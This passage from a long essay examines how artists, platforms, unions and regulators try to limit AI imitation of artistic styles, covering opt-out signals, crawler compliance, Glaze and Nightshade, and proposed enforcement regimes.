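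The illustrators were right about the misuse, but they also punished five people who had lent the company only their own styles. Bendor and Swistak's strictest rule, that anyone who helps a foe becomes one, looks much less attractive when a crowd applies it to named artists on social media.

Celsys, another Japanese company, cancelled a planned image generator for its drawing program, Clip Studio Paint. The Verge (2022) linked the decision to hostility from Japanese artists, after the slogan "No AI Learning" went viral among them following the Mimic affair. Both companies could lose the customers who were complaining, so illustrators had leverage over them, as comics do over a club.

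DeviantArt, whose members are artists, kept its generator, DreamUp, but made concessions. Artists could add their names to a list of blocked prompts. Anyone who posted a DreamUp picture on the site had to credit the artists who had influenced it, and members could report pictures that seemed to imitate someone's style. In unclear cases, DeviantArt would ask the imitated artist to decide, according to *Creatives Fight Back*. This avoids having to prove resemblance, since the artist says whether the picture is too close. But it lets the person who complained, or who stands to benefit from the complaint, decide the case. If ten fantasy painters work in similar styles, each could reject the same picture.

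OpenAI sells mainly to people who do not draw for a living. Its rule against imitating living artists goes back to DALL·E 3. But when it gave ChatGPT a new image generator in March 2025, users began turning their photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *My Neighbor Totoro*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, adopted a Ghibli-style portrait and said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in one hour, according to Authors Alliance's *Ghibli, Ghiblification, Copyright and Style*. The White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of an immigrant's arrest.

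Critics shared a 2016 video in which Hayao Miyazaki, Studio Ghibli's co-founder, called an AI demonstration "an insult to life itself". He was not talking about ChatGPT, but he clearly objected to AI in animation. *AI Doesn't Paint* (Haidar and Jiva, 2025) reports that OpenAI described its approach to living artists as "conservative" while allowing "broader studio styles". Although Miyazaki was alive and many users surely had his films in mind, they could ask for the studio's style instead of his.

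There is a reason to protect a person's style more than a studio's. Authors Alliance, which represents authors, points out that Miyazaki had worked in animation for more than twenty years before he founded Ghibli in 1985. If a company could control a style, an earlier employer might have stopped him from taking his with him. In practice OpenAI's rule protected neither the person nor the studio, since the trend copied the look of Miyazaki's films on a huge scale. Haidar and Jiva add that it copied the look badly. The generated faces were nearly all alike, while the studio gives Haru, in *The Cat Returns*, sharp, angled expressions and Chihiro, in *Spirited Away*, a softer nose and rounded eyes. Mengert had said something similar about her model.

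The Ghibli backlash did not close the gap. The *New Yorker* imitations that Andrew Deck found in October 2026 seem to have got through in much the same way, since users could ask for the magazine's cartoons even though asking for a particular cartoonist's was restricted. A limit on image prompts also doesn't help novelists, because Chakrabarty and colleagues were able to fine-tune ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works.

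Adobe's stock-picture library has one of the clearest written rules. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, last updated in June 2026, bars people who submit AI-generated pictures from using an artist's name in the prompt, title or keywords, or referring to other work with phrases such as "in the style of". The rule covers dead artists as well as living ones. Adobe can easily check titles and keywords, but it usually has to take a contributor's word for the prompt, because the contributor may have used another company's generator. The rule should stop imitations from crowding an artist's name out of search results, as happened to Kelly McKernan. But contributors who imitate an artist anyway aren't allowed to name that artist, so buyers see no credit and the artist loses an easy way to find the picture.

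### Opt-out signals as a norm for machines

An artist who cannot write to every developer can put a notice on her website for their software to read. The oldest such opt-out signal is robots.txt, a plain text file dating from 1994 that lists which parts of a site named crawlers should leave alone. To keep her pictures out of OpenAI's training data, for instance, she would list GPTBot, the company's training crawler. Crawlers can ignore the file, however. *terms.txt* (2026) describes robots.txt and its successors as "declarations with nothing behind them", though European law now gives some opt-out signals legal force.

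Search engines had good reason to respect robots.txt because they needed websites to index, and websites tolerated them because they sent visitors. AI weakens that exchange. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in which Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. Pew does not claim that the summary caused the difference. A training crawler sends no visitors at all, so a website has no traffic to lose by blocking it.

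Most websites have not asked AI crawlers to stay away. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November and could read the robots.txt file of 6,368. Of these, 16.8% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, but only 6.7% blocked its search crawler. Illustrators also have to choose which crawlers to block, since blocking search crawlers can make their portfolios harder to find and lose them commissions.

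Ordinary sites opt out much less often. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, because the sites came from Common Crawl, an archive whose crawler obeys robots.txt and therefore misses many sites that block it. In a random sample of Slovak addresses, 4.30% of the working sites opted out.

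Many of those site owners had not made any decision. Lawenda matched the files with templates that web-hosting companies and shop builders write for their customers. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from companies' default settings, nearly all of them from one shop platform, Shoptet. It had added an opt-out to its customers' sites within a few weeks that summer. Without it, the Czech rate would have been 0.84%. Settings that were on by default reached between 60% and 95% of a company's sites, but those that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1%. At Squarespace, a website builder that offers such a switch, only 0.19% of the live sites in the study used it.

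The numbers cover all kinds of sites, and artists may well care more than shopkeepers do. Still, the numbers complicate any attempt to treat opt-outs as a norm. A developer can argue that a default set by a shop platform doesn't reflect anyone's wishes, and an artist can reply that leaving a setting alone isn't consent either, since hardly anyone changes one. ArtStation's decision in September 2026 to apply its NoAI tag automatically will probably protect far more pictures than the old voluntary tag did, but the tag will be weaker evidence of what each artist wants.

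Site owners are divided too. *terms.txt* cites an analysis that found GPTBot was both the AI crawler sites most often blocked by name and the one they most often explicitly allowed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) mentions an earlier study that found a small but growing number of sites inviting AI crawlers in.

### Do the crawlers obey?

Compliance seems to have worsened as AI traffic grew. TollBit (2025) reports that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 3.3% of requests in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported a figure of 30% for the last quarter of 2025. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge bots for access, so it gains from alarming them, and its customers may not be typical.

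Its latest figure, for the first half of 2026, covers bots that fetch a page when a user asks a chatbot about it, not bots that collect training data. About 15% of the page-fetching bots it identified in Europe reached addresses that a site had told them to avoid (PPC Land, 2026). This is not evidence that training crawlers have improved, or that they are equally bad. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that OpenAI warns site owners in its documentation that the file may not stop ChatGPT's page fetcher. OpenAI is disputing what the rule covers, much as two comics might dispute whether a premise is stock material.

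Violations are also hard to detect. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which bots obeyed strict instructions less often than mild ones, and some posed as other bots that faced fewer restrictions. It also cites a study that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large public dataset of pictures and text. A site owner can sometimes see in her records that a crawler came, but not whether the developer trained on what it took.

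Several groups have proposed more precise signals, which Hutiri and colleagues compare.

| Signal | Where a site puts it | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | One file for the whole site | Which named crawlers may fetch which parts |
| Content Signals, from Cloudflare | A line in robots.txt | Separate choices about search, AI input and AI training |
| AI Preferences, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards | Whole site, page or single item | Separate choices about training, output and search |
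| TDMRep, a protocol for text and data mining | Whole site, page or inside the file itself | A refusal, or custom terms of use |

Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of copyright licences, has also proposed CC signals, which would let people who manage a collection of works ask developers who use it for something in return, such as credit. This is closer to how chefs and fans treat borrowing than a flat refusal is, but it depends even more on developers' goodwill.

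None of these signals lets an artist say that a model may learn from her pictures but not imitate her style, although a choice about output comes close. A signal on her own site doesn't cover copies on clients' sites, which may hold most copies of a working illustrator's pictures. It also would not have stopped Kalu, who needed only 32 pictures and trained on them himself. Hutiri and colleagues, who work for Sony's AI division, propose checking each user's request against conditions set by the artist. That would address style directly, but only in products whose developers install the check.

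### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists now alter their pictures instead of asking the people who build models not to imitate them. After professional artists approached researchers at the University of Chicago in September 2022, the researchers developed Glaze, a program that makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. A person sees nearly the same picture, but a model trained on it should learn a different style. *Glaze* (2023) describes how artists, including Karla Ortiz, advised the team on how much visible change they would accept and helped circulate its surveys. The team also asked artists to judge whether the protection worked, since they would recognise an imitation of their style.

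Glaze is one of the few measures artists have tried that is aimed at people like Kalu. It does not depend on him reading a notice, caring about Mengert's feelings or using a particular host. Nightshade, a later tool from the same group, is aimed at developers who collect pictures in bulk. It alters a picture so that a model trained on enough such pictures learns to connect words with the wrong images. It is meant to make ignoring artists' wishes expensive, so it is a sanction as well as a defence.

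When a rancher in Shasta County did not care about gossip, residents turned to harsher self-help. Nightshade can likewise affect developers who don't care about shaming. It also has a similar drawback, because an altered picture harms any model trained on it, including one whose developer believed in good faith that the artist had agreed. One artist's altered pictures will barely affect a model trained on billions, so many artists must use Nightshade for one another's benefit. Glaze helps the individual artist who uses it, but neither tool can change pictures that other people have already downloaded, which include years of Rutkowski's work.

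## Whose norms would apply, and should anyone control a style?

An artist who runs her pictures through Nightshade is enforcing a rule on people who may never have agreed to it. Kalu, for example, had not agreed to it. Sanctions can make a rule effective, but they don't show that it is fair or that the people enforcing it are entitled to make it.

### The case for leaving style free

Most artists work in styles they did not invent. Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* uses the example of Nirvana, Pearl Jam and Silverchair, grunge bands that all combined sludgy guitars with intense vocals. If the first two had owned that sound, Silverchair might have been in legal trouble. Authors Alliance predicts that a right in style would make people rush to claim new styles, while everyone else avoided anything similar.

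A rule could protect personal styles and leave genres alone. Creative Commons itself points out that comics readers can easily tell Jack Kirby's Spider-Man from Todd McFarlane's. Graffiti writers already protect personal lettering while leaving arrows and crowns free to all. But skilled writers judge those cases among themselves, while a company or a court would have to draw the line for strangers using AI.

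Authors Alliance's point about Miyazaki applies to other artists too, since any artist could lose control of her style to a company she had worked for. *Copying style, Extracting value* (2024), a study of illustrators in New York, reports that illustrators traditionally license each picture for a particular use, but more clients now offer work-for-hire contracts, under which the artist never owns the copyright and cannot show the picture in her portfolio. Clients who can insist on these terms could presumably insist on owning her style too. Noble and McSherry (2026) similarly argue in *EFF to Courts* that stronger copyright over AI would "lock in existing gatekeepers" without helping individual artists.

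The best answer is to let artists license control of their style but not sell it. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended this approach for digital replicas of people's faces and voices, with licences usually limited to five or ten years. A similar rule for style would stop a studio from owning an artist's style permanently, though the studio could still demand a long licence. The rule would not prevent a rush to claim styles.

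Another argument is that AI should meet the same standard as people. In *Critics of Generative AI Are Worrying About the Wrong IP Issues*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, Castro notes that artists legally sell Pixar-style portraits and that anyone may commission a poem in the style of Dr. Seuss. Castro would still prosecute someone who passed off drawings as the work of Bill Watterson, who drew *Calvin and Hobbes*.

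Castro adds that no artist contributes much to a general model. The painter Thomas Kinkade, the most common artist in a sample of 12 million of Stable Diffusion's training images, appeared 9,268 times. Castro puts his share at 0.0015% of all 600 million images, but this divides a count from the sample by the size of the whole collection. Kinkade's share of the sample was about 0.08%, and his true share of the collection probably lies between the two figures, which is still tiny. But all 32 pictures in Kalu's style model were Mengert's, so the argument fails for the models that imitate individuals most directly.

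### The case for restraint

*How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the novelist David Baldacci told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that when he found an AI system could imitate his storylines, it felt as if someone had "stolen" everything he had ever created. Mengert suspected that Kalu had thought of her as "more of a brand" than a person. Baldacci and Mengert both objected to the lack of consent.

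In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, one participant compared training without consent to tracing another fan's drawing, which fan artists already condemn. The comparison supports a rule about training better than one about style, because a tracer copies a particular drawing. Another participant thought that asking permission would make generative AI "a lot more ethical", but still worried that people would use the models to make derogatory pictures, so her agreement to training would not have covered every later use.

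Castro replies that people who show their work in public already accept that others will study it without permission. But an artist who put her portfolio online in 2015 knew that students might learn from it, and could hardly have expected that a stranger could take two and a half hours to turn it into a tool for imitating her.

Artists also argue that AI threatens their livelihoods. Meng and colleagues cite research showing that AI's efficiency has pushed down pay, especially for freelancers and early-career artists. Competition that lowers prices is not usually considered wrong, and photography presumably took work from portrait painters. The artists' best answer is that AI was trained on their own pictures. Even Kalu acknowledged that his case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

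The argument from identity is that a style expresses the person who developed it, but artists do not always recognise themselves in the imitations. *The Art That Poses Back* (2026) asked contemporary artists to grade ChatGPT's pastiches of their work. The mean grade for recognising their own style was 3.58, which the researchers call very low. The New York study gave four illustrators style models trained on 30 of their own pictures each. They recognised their colours, textures and shading, but one said that the model "chops them up so weirdly". The study used a several-year-old version of Stable Diffusion, and newer models should do better.

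If an artist does not recognise her style in the imitation, most of the harm to her identity comes from the use of her name, which was Mengert's main complaint. But taking names off the models would not have been enough for two of the seven illustrators the researchers in New York had approached. They refused to take part because seeing a machine easily reproduce their life's work would be too confronting.

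### Does scale justify a separate rule for machines?

Several commenters told the Copyright Office that time and labour used to limit the harm human imitators could do. A generator that takes seven seconds per picture can make 520 imitations in about an hour, while someone painting one a week would need ten years to make that many. Even Authors Alliance, which opposes protecting style, called the Ghibli trend a "tsunami of images". Liang and Lu describe a split among scholars. Some think that AI's scale and accuracy, and its ability to replace the original artist, weaken the reasons for leaving style unprotected. Others think that treating imitation as infringement would stretch copyright beyond its purpose.

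A rule that worked when imitation was slow may not work when it is instant, so the scale of AI imitation is a good reason to reconsider the rule. But counting pictures overstates the harm, because someone who turns a photograph of her dog into a Ghibli scene would probably never have hired an illustrator.

Cheap imitation for commercial use is also older than AI. *Copying style, Extracting value* describes studios whose employees produced illustrations in any style for a fraction of a freelancer's fee. The researchers regard this practice as a forerunner of AI imitation, and as harmful too. They say they want to support freelance artists.

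If scale is the problem, a rule should cover those studios and leave the dog's owner alone. Scale by itself therefore justifies limits on anyone's mass or commercial imitation, but not a special rule for machines. Adobe has proposed a federal law that would let artists sue anyone who intentionally imitates their personal style with AI tools for commercial gain. The law would not apply to the dog's owner, but it would not apply to a studio whose employees imitated the artist by hand either. Adobe would need another argument to justify treating the studio differently, such as the lack of consent to training. It could also argue that a rule about AI is a convenient shortcut, since most large-scale imitation will now involve AI.

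### Artists disagree with one another

Artists do not form a single community that could settle these arguments. In *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025) analysed the answers that 252 practising artists in the United States gave to an earlier survey of 459 people.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should have to disclose their training images in detail | 81.0% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
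| AI models are a threat to art workers | 60.6% | 17.5% | 21.9% |
| AI art models are a positive development in art | 46.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| AI artwork in my style should be my property | 43.7% | 20.2% | 36.1% |

Artists came close to a shared view only on disclosure. More of them wanted to own AI imitations of their style than did not, but chance could explain the gap in a sample this size. Also, the question was about ownership, and some artists may object to an imitation without wanting to own it.

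Artists' views were also too varied to sort into two camps. More than a fifth considered AI both a threat and a positive development. Across five issues, the 252 artists held 137 different combinations of views, and only 18 people shared the most common one. The artists wanted to own imitations of their style but would have donated their work for training, so they apparently wanted control rather than money.

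These answers date from 2024 or earlier, and the sample included 108 painters but only six illustrators. Lovato, Zimmerman and Karson, who worked on the original survey, report in *Understanding artists’ perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (2025) that photographers and designers were more favourable to generative AI than sculptors and craftspeople.

Some artists defend AI. In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV wrote that algorithms "lack the spark of humanity". The artist and curator Sarp Kerem Yavuz replied in *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art* (2026) that artists choose how much control to exercise over any tool. Yavuz was defending artists who work carefully with AI, not people who sell imitations of someone else's style. But a group that treated every use of AI as a betrayal would exclude these careful artists from making its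 rules.

### What model makers expect of one another

Many people who build and share style models also have norms, which favour open reuse. When Google announced DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject or style from a few pictures, in August 2022, it withheld the code because people might use it to mislead viewers. *Invasive Diffusion* recounts that an Amazon engineer publicly released a working version eleven days later. Kalu used DreamBooth to imitate Mengert. He hoped to make comics that would have taken him years to draw, and people like him can fairly argue that strict control of style would keep newcomers out.

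But they do not all agree either. The most popular comment on Kalu's Reddit post asked how he thought Mengert felt now that thousands of people could copy her style. *The Prompt Artists* (2023) describes prolific users of image generators who write prompt templates with blank slots for others to fill in. They try to develop distinctive styles, and some search the web for similar images to check that their own work is new. They value originality much as illustrators do, but they share their templates by choice, whereas Mengert had no choice about people copying her style.

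Community norms can also be bad. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) argues that Civitai's design and norms, which encourage users to make personalised models and derivative pictures, can make the site more tolerant of abuse and less welcoming to some users. Women were the main targets of the abuse. Neither illustrators nor model makers have a duty to defer to a norm just because the other group holds it.

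Some developers share the artists' concerns. *Learning Jazz Pianist Style with Cross-Attention Conditioning* (2026) compares its model to the studies that the pianist Dick Hyman wrote to teach other players' styles, and urges anyone who builds on the work to consider consent and credit. However, developers who ignore this request face no consequences.

### Who decides?

The Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments from 67 countries before it declined to recommend a right in style. Companies, by contrast, can write rules about style without asking anybody. In July 2026 ChatGPT stopped helping users write like Hemingway, according to Euronews' *Copyright win* (2026). Despite that headline, American copyright does not generally protect a writing style. The copyright in Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* has also expired, so anyone in the United States may reprint the whole book.

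One objection is that such rules privately create a monopoly that lawmakers chose not to grant. Justice Black made a similar complaint about the Fashion Originators' Guild. The companies' best reply is that one company's refusal binds nobody else, whereas the Guild's members acted together. A writer can still imitate Hemingway by hand or with another model. This reply weakens if the few companies with the best models all adopt the same rule, or if payment companies impose one on every host.

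It is also unclear how firmly lawmakers have decided. The Copyright Office left room to reconsider, and Giella reports that the Congress that begins in January 2027 might be the first to take up comprehensive legislation on AI and copyright. Until then, artists and companies can fairly say they are filling a gap, but that gives them no right to speak for everyone the rules affect.

Newcomers have little say in these rules and benefit little from them. Lovato and colleagues mention image generators that no longer imitate "established artists". A filter that blocks famous names does not protect an illustrator the company has never heard of, whose style may be just as easy to copy with a few dozen pictures. If artists settled competing claims as comedians do, by favouring whoever appeared on television first, well-known artists would also win most disputes over who developed a style.

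Foreign artists face similar problems. An American company's rule may apply to users in dozens of countries, whatever their lawmakers have decided. An illustrator in Jakarta who wants Microsoft to limit imitations of her work must first learn that she can ask. Chinese illustrators, whose standardised training already exposes them to false accusations of using AI, could also find it harder to prove that a style is theirs.

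Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein argue that public debate misrepresents even American artists. They used software to sort 125 articles, podcasts, legal filings and other documents into 20 topics by similarity of meaning. They then turned the 252 artists' survey answers into short statements and matched each to its nearest topic. Two topics accounted for 95% of the statements, while 15 topics, including copyright law and tools such as Glaze, had none.

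They conclude that people discuss artists' rights without artists taking part, but their method doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The software matched the statements that AI is good for art and that it is bad for art to the same topic, so it was probably detecting subject and phrasing more than opinion. The documents also included interviews with artists. A company or legislator who wants to know what artists think about style would learn more by asking them directly, and would need a sample larger than six illustrators.

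## Which mixed regimes could work, and what sanctions would they need?

A company that knew exactly what artists wanted would still have little reason to comply unless someone could force it to. Artists cannot do this alone, because most people who imitate a style with AI want nothing from them. But nearly everyone involved depends on someone. A hobbyist needs a site to host his style model, the site needs a payment company, and a publisher needs illustrators for its next book. A hybrid regime can use these dependencies to punish copying, as long as it meets the deterrence condition, which requires the expected loss from punishment to be at least as large as the gain from copying.

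| Party | What they can lose | Who can take it away | Can the threat deter them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist in the community | Reputation, commissions, a platform's certification | Colleagues, buyers, platforms | Usually, if established. Seldom, if a newcomer can open another account |
| Person typing prompts | An account with one AI product | The developer | Rarely, because other products remain |
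| Maker of a style model | An audience, credit, earnings from the model | The host | Only if the maker wants these things |
| Host | Card payments, advertisers | Payment companies, advertisers, courts | Yes, but payment companies have acted over sexual content and real people, not style |
| Developer | Customers, data licences, money in fines | Customers, large rights holders, regulators | By artists only if they are its main customers, otherwise by regulators or courts |
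| Commercial buyer | Illustrators' goodwill, sales, agreed damages | Illustrators, customers, arbitrators | Often with a contract, seldom without one |

Individual users are hard to punish, and there is little point in punishing them, since they usually earn nothing from what they generate. Developers and commercial buyers have more to gain and more to lose.

### Deterring a publisher and a developer

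Suppose, with invented figures, that a publisher can commission a cover from an illustrator for $6,000 or buy an AI imitation of her style for $500, and that there is a 30% chance she notices and can show what happened. If all she can do is refuse to work for the publisher again, finding another illustrator might cost it $1,000. Its expected loss is $300, much less than the $5,500 it saves by buying the imitation.

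Now suppose the publisher had promised, in a contract for an earlier book, not to buy imitations of her style. An arbitrator can award her $10,000 and order a new cover, which costs the publisher another $15,000. Getting caught now costs the publisher $26,000 in total, an expected loss of $7,800, so it would do better to commission her.

The arbitrator must also be accurate. If honest publishers face a 5% chance of wrongful punishment, buying the imitation raises the risk of punishment by 25 percentage points, which adds $6,500 to the expected penalty and is still enough to deter them. If they face a 10% chance, buying it adds only $5,200, and the imitation becomes profitable again.

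A developer is harder to sanction. Suppose one with a turnover of €2 billion earns an extra €20 million a year by letting users ask for living artists' styles. It does this openly, so detection is certain. But if 50,000 artists subscribe at €240 a year and all of them leave, it loses only €12 million and is still ahead. Artists have far more power over a company like Celsys, which dropped its image generator. If such a company earned €40 million a year from artists and expected the generator to bring in €2 million, losing one artist in twenty would cancel out the gain.

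Under its AI Act, the European Union can usually fine a large developer at most 3% of turnover, which would be €60 million for the company with €2 billion in turnover. A one-in-three chance of that fine would cancel out the €20 million the company gains in a year. But if the regulator took three years to act, the company would already have gained €60 million, so even a certain fine would only take back its profit.

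### Five designs

| Design | Rule | Who detects breaches | Who judges | Sanction | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and union agreements | No imitation or training without consent | The artist or union | An arbitrator | Damages, replacement of the work | Binds only those who sign |
| Certification marks | Only approved work or models carry the mark | Auditors, rivals, buyers | The certifier | Loss of the mark | Buyers must care about it |
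| Platform and payment conditions | No style model of a living artist without consent | Artists who complain | The host or an outside panel | Removal, lost income | Users can move to another site |
| Right of attribution | Disclose whose work trained the model | Anyone who inspects the file | A court or regulator | Damages or fines | Imitation continues |
| Binding opt-outs | Do not train on work whose owner has opted out | Site owners, regulators | A regulator or court | Fines, lawsuits | Covers training more than imitation |

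### Contracts and union agreements

An illustrator could ask a client not to train a model on her pictures or put her name in a prompt. She could also require the client to keep records of how it made any similar picture, because without them she could rarely prove a breach. She could not as easily make up for weak detection by demanding huge sums, because American courts generally enforce agreed damages only when the amount is a reasonable estimate of the harm rather than a punishment.

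Hollywood's unions have negotiated rules on AI for whole industries. Under the 2023 agreement of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), studios may not treat AI as a writer, and must tell writers when material they are given is AI-generated. The agreement that took effect in May 2026 keeps these protections, according to WGA (2026). It also requires companies to notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it cannot veto the licence, and payment is not guaranteed. The new terms cover training, not imitation of a writer's style.

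The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a stronger sanction. Its July 2026 agreement covers "synthetics", realistic AI-generated characters that do not resemble any identifiable performer. Producers declared that they do not intend to give a synthetic a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". A producer who wants to use one must notify and bargain with the union. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages exceeding what a human actor would have earned, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

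To deter studios, damages must exceed the actor's pay. If a studio saves $50,000 by using a synthetic performer and has a 50% chance of losing in arbitration, an award of $50,000 would still leave it $25,000 ahead on average. The arbitrator would have to award at least $100,000 to remove that gain.

The union was expected to ask for a levy equal to a human actor's pay, but two studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*). The agreement does not define "significant additional value", and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, considers that uncertainty a deterrent in itself. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit into the shooting schedule. But the uncertainty also discourages uses that an arbitrator would allow and gives small producers little guidance.

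Under this rule, the union doesn't have to prove whose acting a synthetic performer imitates, only that it replaced a human actor without good reason. Illustrators could similarly ask a publisher to justify replacing a commission with AI, whatever the picture's style.

Illustrators could also copy the actors' agreement on digital replicas, which are AI copies of real performers. A producer that transfers a replica to another company stays responsible for how that company uses it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the owner accepts the same duties in writing. An illustrator who lets a client train a style model on her work needs similar protection, because the client might sell the model. Producers also may not use a replica during a strike if using it requires the performer's consent and the performer could refuse to work. Illustrators would need a similar rule, because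 otherwise a client could replace an artist with her own style model while she was negotiating her fee.

However, most illustrators cannot bargain collectively as actors do. An association of freelancers can publish a model contract, but if its members jointly refuse to work without it, they risk the antitrust liability that ended the Fashion Originators' Guild. The contract also would not bind a publisher that has never hired the artist.

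### Certification marks

A certification mark shows buyers that a product meets a standard set by someone other than the seller. In 2024, the non-profit Fairly Trained began certifying AI developers that had permission to use their training data. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, started a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. Both kinds of mark are voluntary, so they raise fewer objections than a ban.

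American trademark law bars the owner of a certification mark from selling the kind of goods it certifies and from refusing the mark to anyone who meets the standard. An association of illustrators therefore could not deny its mark to an unpopular artist whose work qualified. Comedians' sanctions have no such safeguard, and an accused comic's popularity seems to affect how others judge him.

Losing the mark must also cost an illustrator more than she gains by cheating. Suppose she earns $40,000 a year, of which the mark accounts for $4,000, and that secretly using AI would let her take on another $15,000 of work. Losing the mark for a year would not deter her even if detection were certain. If she lost it for five years, the chance of detection would have to be more than 75% to deter her, ignoring any discount for later losses. A mark would deter her much more if publishers hired only certified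 illustrators, but then it would work as a licence to practise, and the certifier would need to be far more careful about mistakes.

New European rules may make checking easier. Since August 2026, AI-generated content has had to carry machine-readable marks, and more than 180 organisations have signed a code on marking, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A certifier could scan submitted pictures for these marks, but would miss anyone who had removed them.

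A human-authorship mark does little about style imitation, since someone can copy Rutkowski's style by hand and still qualify. A consent mark for developers who train only on licensed pictures does more, because their models could not have learned his style from his own paintings without permission. They could still have learned it from paid imitators.

### Conditions set by platforms and payment companies

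Hosts can act against the makers of style models, whom contracts and marks mostly don't affect. After Civitai banned models of real people, roughly one in ten of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face, and others may have reappeared elsewhere. Removal doesn't keep every model offline, but it makes models harder to find and takes away their makers' audience.

A workable rule could forbid hosts from distributing a model that targets a living artist's style without her consent. The model's name, its description or a training set drawn mostly from her work would show that it targets her style. The rule would still allow general fantasy models, but it would have stopped Kalu from offering his model of Mengert's style, even after he removed her name.

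Hosts should not let the complaining artist decide the case, as DeviantArt did when cases were unclear. The system for internet domain names is a better example. Since 1999, people who register .com addresses have agreed in their contracts to a procedure for resolving disputes with trademark owners. An independent panel decides from written submissions. It can only cancel or transfer the registration, and the loser can go to court. A host could write a similar procedure into its terms for uploading models, with removal as the main remedy, so that uploaders agree in advance to who decides disputes.

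Payment companies are poor judges of style, so they would do less damage if they required hosts to have a fair complaints procedure and checked that the hosts followed it. Artists would first have to persuade them that unresolved complaints are a business risk.

### A right of attribution

In 2023 the artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 images in his style for sale under his name on a marketplace for NFTs (digital ownership tokens). Geddes uses the case in *The New Art Forgers* to introduce a gap in American law. Artists probably have a remedy when a seller puts their name on an AI imitation. But if the seller uses another name or none, the Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* generally prevents artists from suing under trademark law for the missing credit. Justice Antonin Scalia did not want courts to have to trace all of a work's sources.

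Geddes proposes that Congress create a right of attribution limited to AI. Developers would use the metadata stored inside each file their models produce to disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. For example, a user called 5you trained a model entirely on the work of the late illustrator Kim Jung Gi. The label on its pictures could say that the model was trained on Kim's work and that Kim did not endorse the result. This would credit artists as a source without making them look like the author.

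Geddes tests whether a duty to credit should apply only to AI by imagining an assistant who studied Kim's style for years and painted new pictures in it after his death. Most people would be less sure that she owed him credit than that an AI developer did. A duty to credit every influence would also have no clear limit, since a painter of a sleeping woman might have to name Manet, Titian and many others. But a developer can keep a list of the files it used. This is a better reason for a separate rule for machines than the scale of AI imitation, because it bases the rule on something only developers do.

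The right would be easy to apply to 5you's model but hard to apply to one trained on billions of pictures. Geddes points to open-source software, where some lists of required credits run to tens of thousands of pages that almost nobody reads. One solution would be to credit only people who contributed more than a set share of the training data. The WGA uses a similar threshold, generally giving the first writer of an original screenplay a credit for contributing more than 33% of the final script. But Geddes points out that a single answer can rely entirely on someone whose work is a tiny part of the training data. When Geddes asked Anthropic's Claude to describe a well-known theory of privacy, it did so without naming Helen Nissenbaum, who developed it.

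Crediting the sources of each output would solve this, but researchers cannot yet reliably trace an output to particular training data. Developers could still credit some imitations of style. When a user types Rutkowski's name, the developer knows whose style the user wants and could record that name in the output file.

Some fans already do this work. Under TikTok videos of family photographs that ChatGPT had turned into watercolours, they listed illustrators whose style they recognised, such as Jan Brett. Geddes considers relying on such volunteers unfair and unsustainable.

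A missing credit usually does too little harm to be worth a lawsuit, so a right to credit would need fixed damages or a regulator that could fine developers for systematic breaches. Users can also strip the metadata from a file. Credit would not have helped Studio Ghibli, since people already knew where the style came from. Geddes accepts this limit because the proposal is meant to allow imitation while protecting artists' reputations.

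Geddes favors attribution over a broader definition of infringement. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case brought by authors, but suggested that AI training could still be unlawful if it flooded the market with competing works, even ones that did not closely resemble the originals. Geddes fears that this test would restrict human artists too. If courts adopt it, though, developers will have much more reason to negotiate with illustrators over style.

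### Opt-outs with legal force

European copyright law lets rights holders reserve their works from commercial text and data mining, the automated analysis on which AI training relies. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, as explained in Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025).

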